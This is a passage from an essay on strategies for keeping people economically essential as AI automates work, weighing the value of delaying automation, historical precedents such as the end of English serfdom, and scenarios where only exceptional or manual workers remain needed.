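The best defense of Drago and Laine's strategy is that they want people to stay essential only long enough to secure those other protections. The goal therefore doesn't have to be good forever, and most of its drawbacks are temporary.

The end of serfdom in England is an encouraging precedent because workers' temporary advantage produced a lasting freedom. Labor was scarce for perhaps 150 years after the Black Death. The population then recovered, and inequality rose again in the sixteenth century, but serfdom didn't return. Domar's theory suggests a less encouraging explanation, that landlords had no reason to bring serfdom back once workers were cheap. The precedent is also limited because English workers were still necessary after they became less scarce.

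Greenblatt doubts that augmentation would delay full automation much. Companies already have enormous incentives to make people with AI more productive, so a few more people working on this would change little. More productive people would also speed up AI research, which could bring full automation sooner. In a comment on *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, Greenblatt wrote that in the best case, tools that complement people would make full automation come "a bit later" or give people more help before it arrives.

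Laine replied to Greenblatt that even a short period could be valuable, because AI may let people achieve a great deal in the last years of human work. A carpenter who used AI to build a business in those years would enter the next period with customers and capital. Laine also thinks the rush toward autonomous agents comes largely from the beliefs of a few companies. He guessed that culture and earlier choices explain about 50 percent of it, where others might say 5 percent. Another reader disagreed, arguing that replacing people outright is worth so much more than assisting them that developers would have pursued autonomous agents anyway.

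The value of the extra time depends largely on how long it lasts and whether anyone uses it. Three more years would usually include only one national election. That is enough time to pass a law that politicians have already drafted, but probably not enough to start a movement, win power and change a constitution. A slow transition is also dangerous because people may not notice what they are losing until it is gone. Drago and Laine expect AI to advance too quickly for the losses to go unnoticed.

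It is reasonable for a country to pay to delay job losses if it uses the time to build something that will last. A government that protected jobs for ten years and did nothing else would spend a lot of money and then face the same problem with an older workforce.

### If only exceptional people are needed

AI might not make everyone unnecessary at the same time. Drago and Laine expect people with AI to be most useful at the frontier of a field. If so, a small number of scientists, founders and engineers could stay essential after most workers no longer are. Elsewhere in the series, Drago and Laine predict that AI will eventually replace even these people and that social mobility will stop.

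Until then, governments would have a reason to search for talent, but not to educate everyone for long. Suppose a country needs the work of only one adult in a thousand, and a test at age 12 can identify most of them. It would have a selfish reason to pay for good primary schools and for the advanced education of one child in a thousand. The other 999 would have to rely on politics for the rest of their schooling, and for their health care and pensions.

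Some of the one in a thousand would use their leverage to help everyone else, as union members with rare skills have sometimes gone on strike for lower-paid colleagues. But a company could offer each of them a fortune to keep working, which would be much cheaper than paying everyone. They would be in roughly the position of the charioteers, whom rulers needed badly and rewarded well, while most people had no bronze.

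The people who stay essential could also be ordinary workers. Drago and Laine consider the possibility that robots develop slowly, so that office jobs disappear while plumbers, cleaners and nurses keep theirs for a few more years. Wages would then be more equal, and a much larger group would keep its leverage. But millions of educated people would be left without the careers they expected, which Drago and Laine think could destabilize society.
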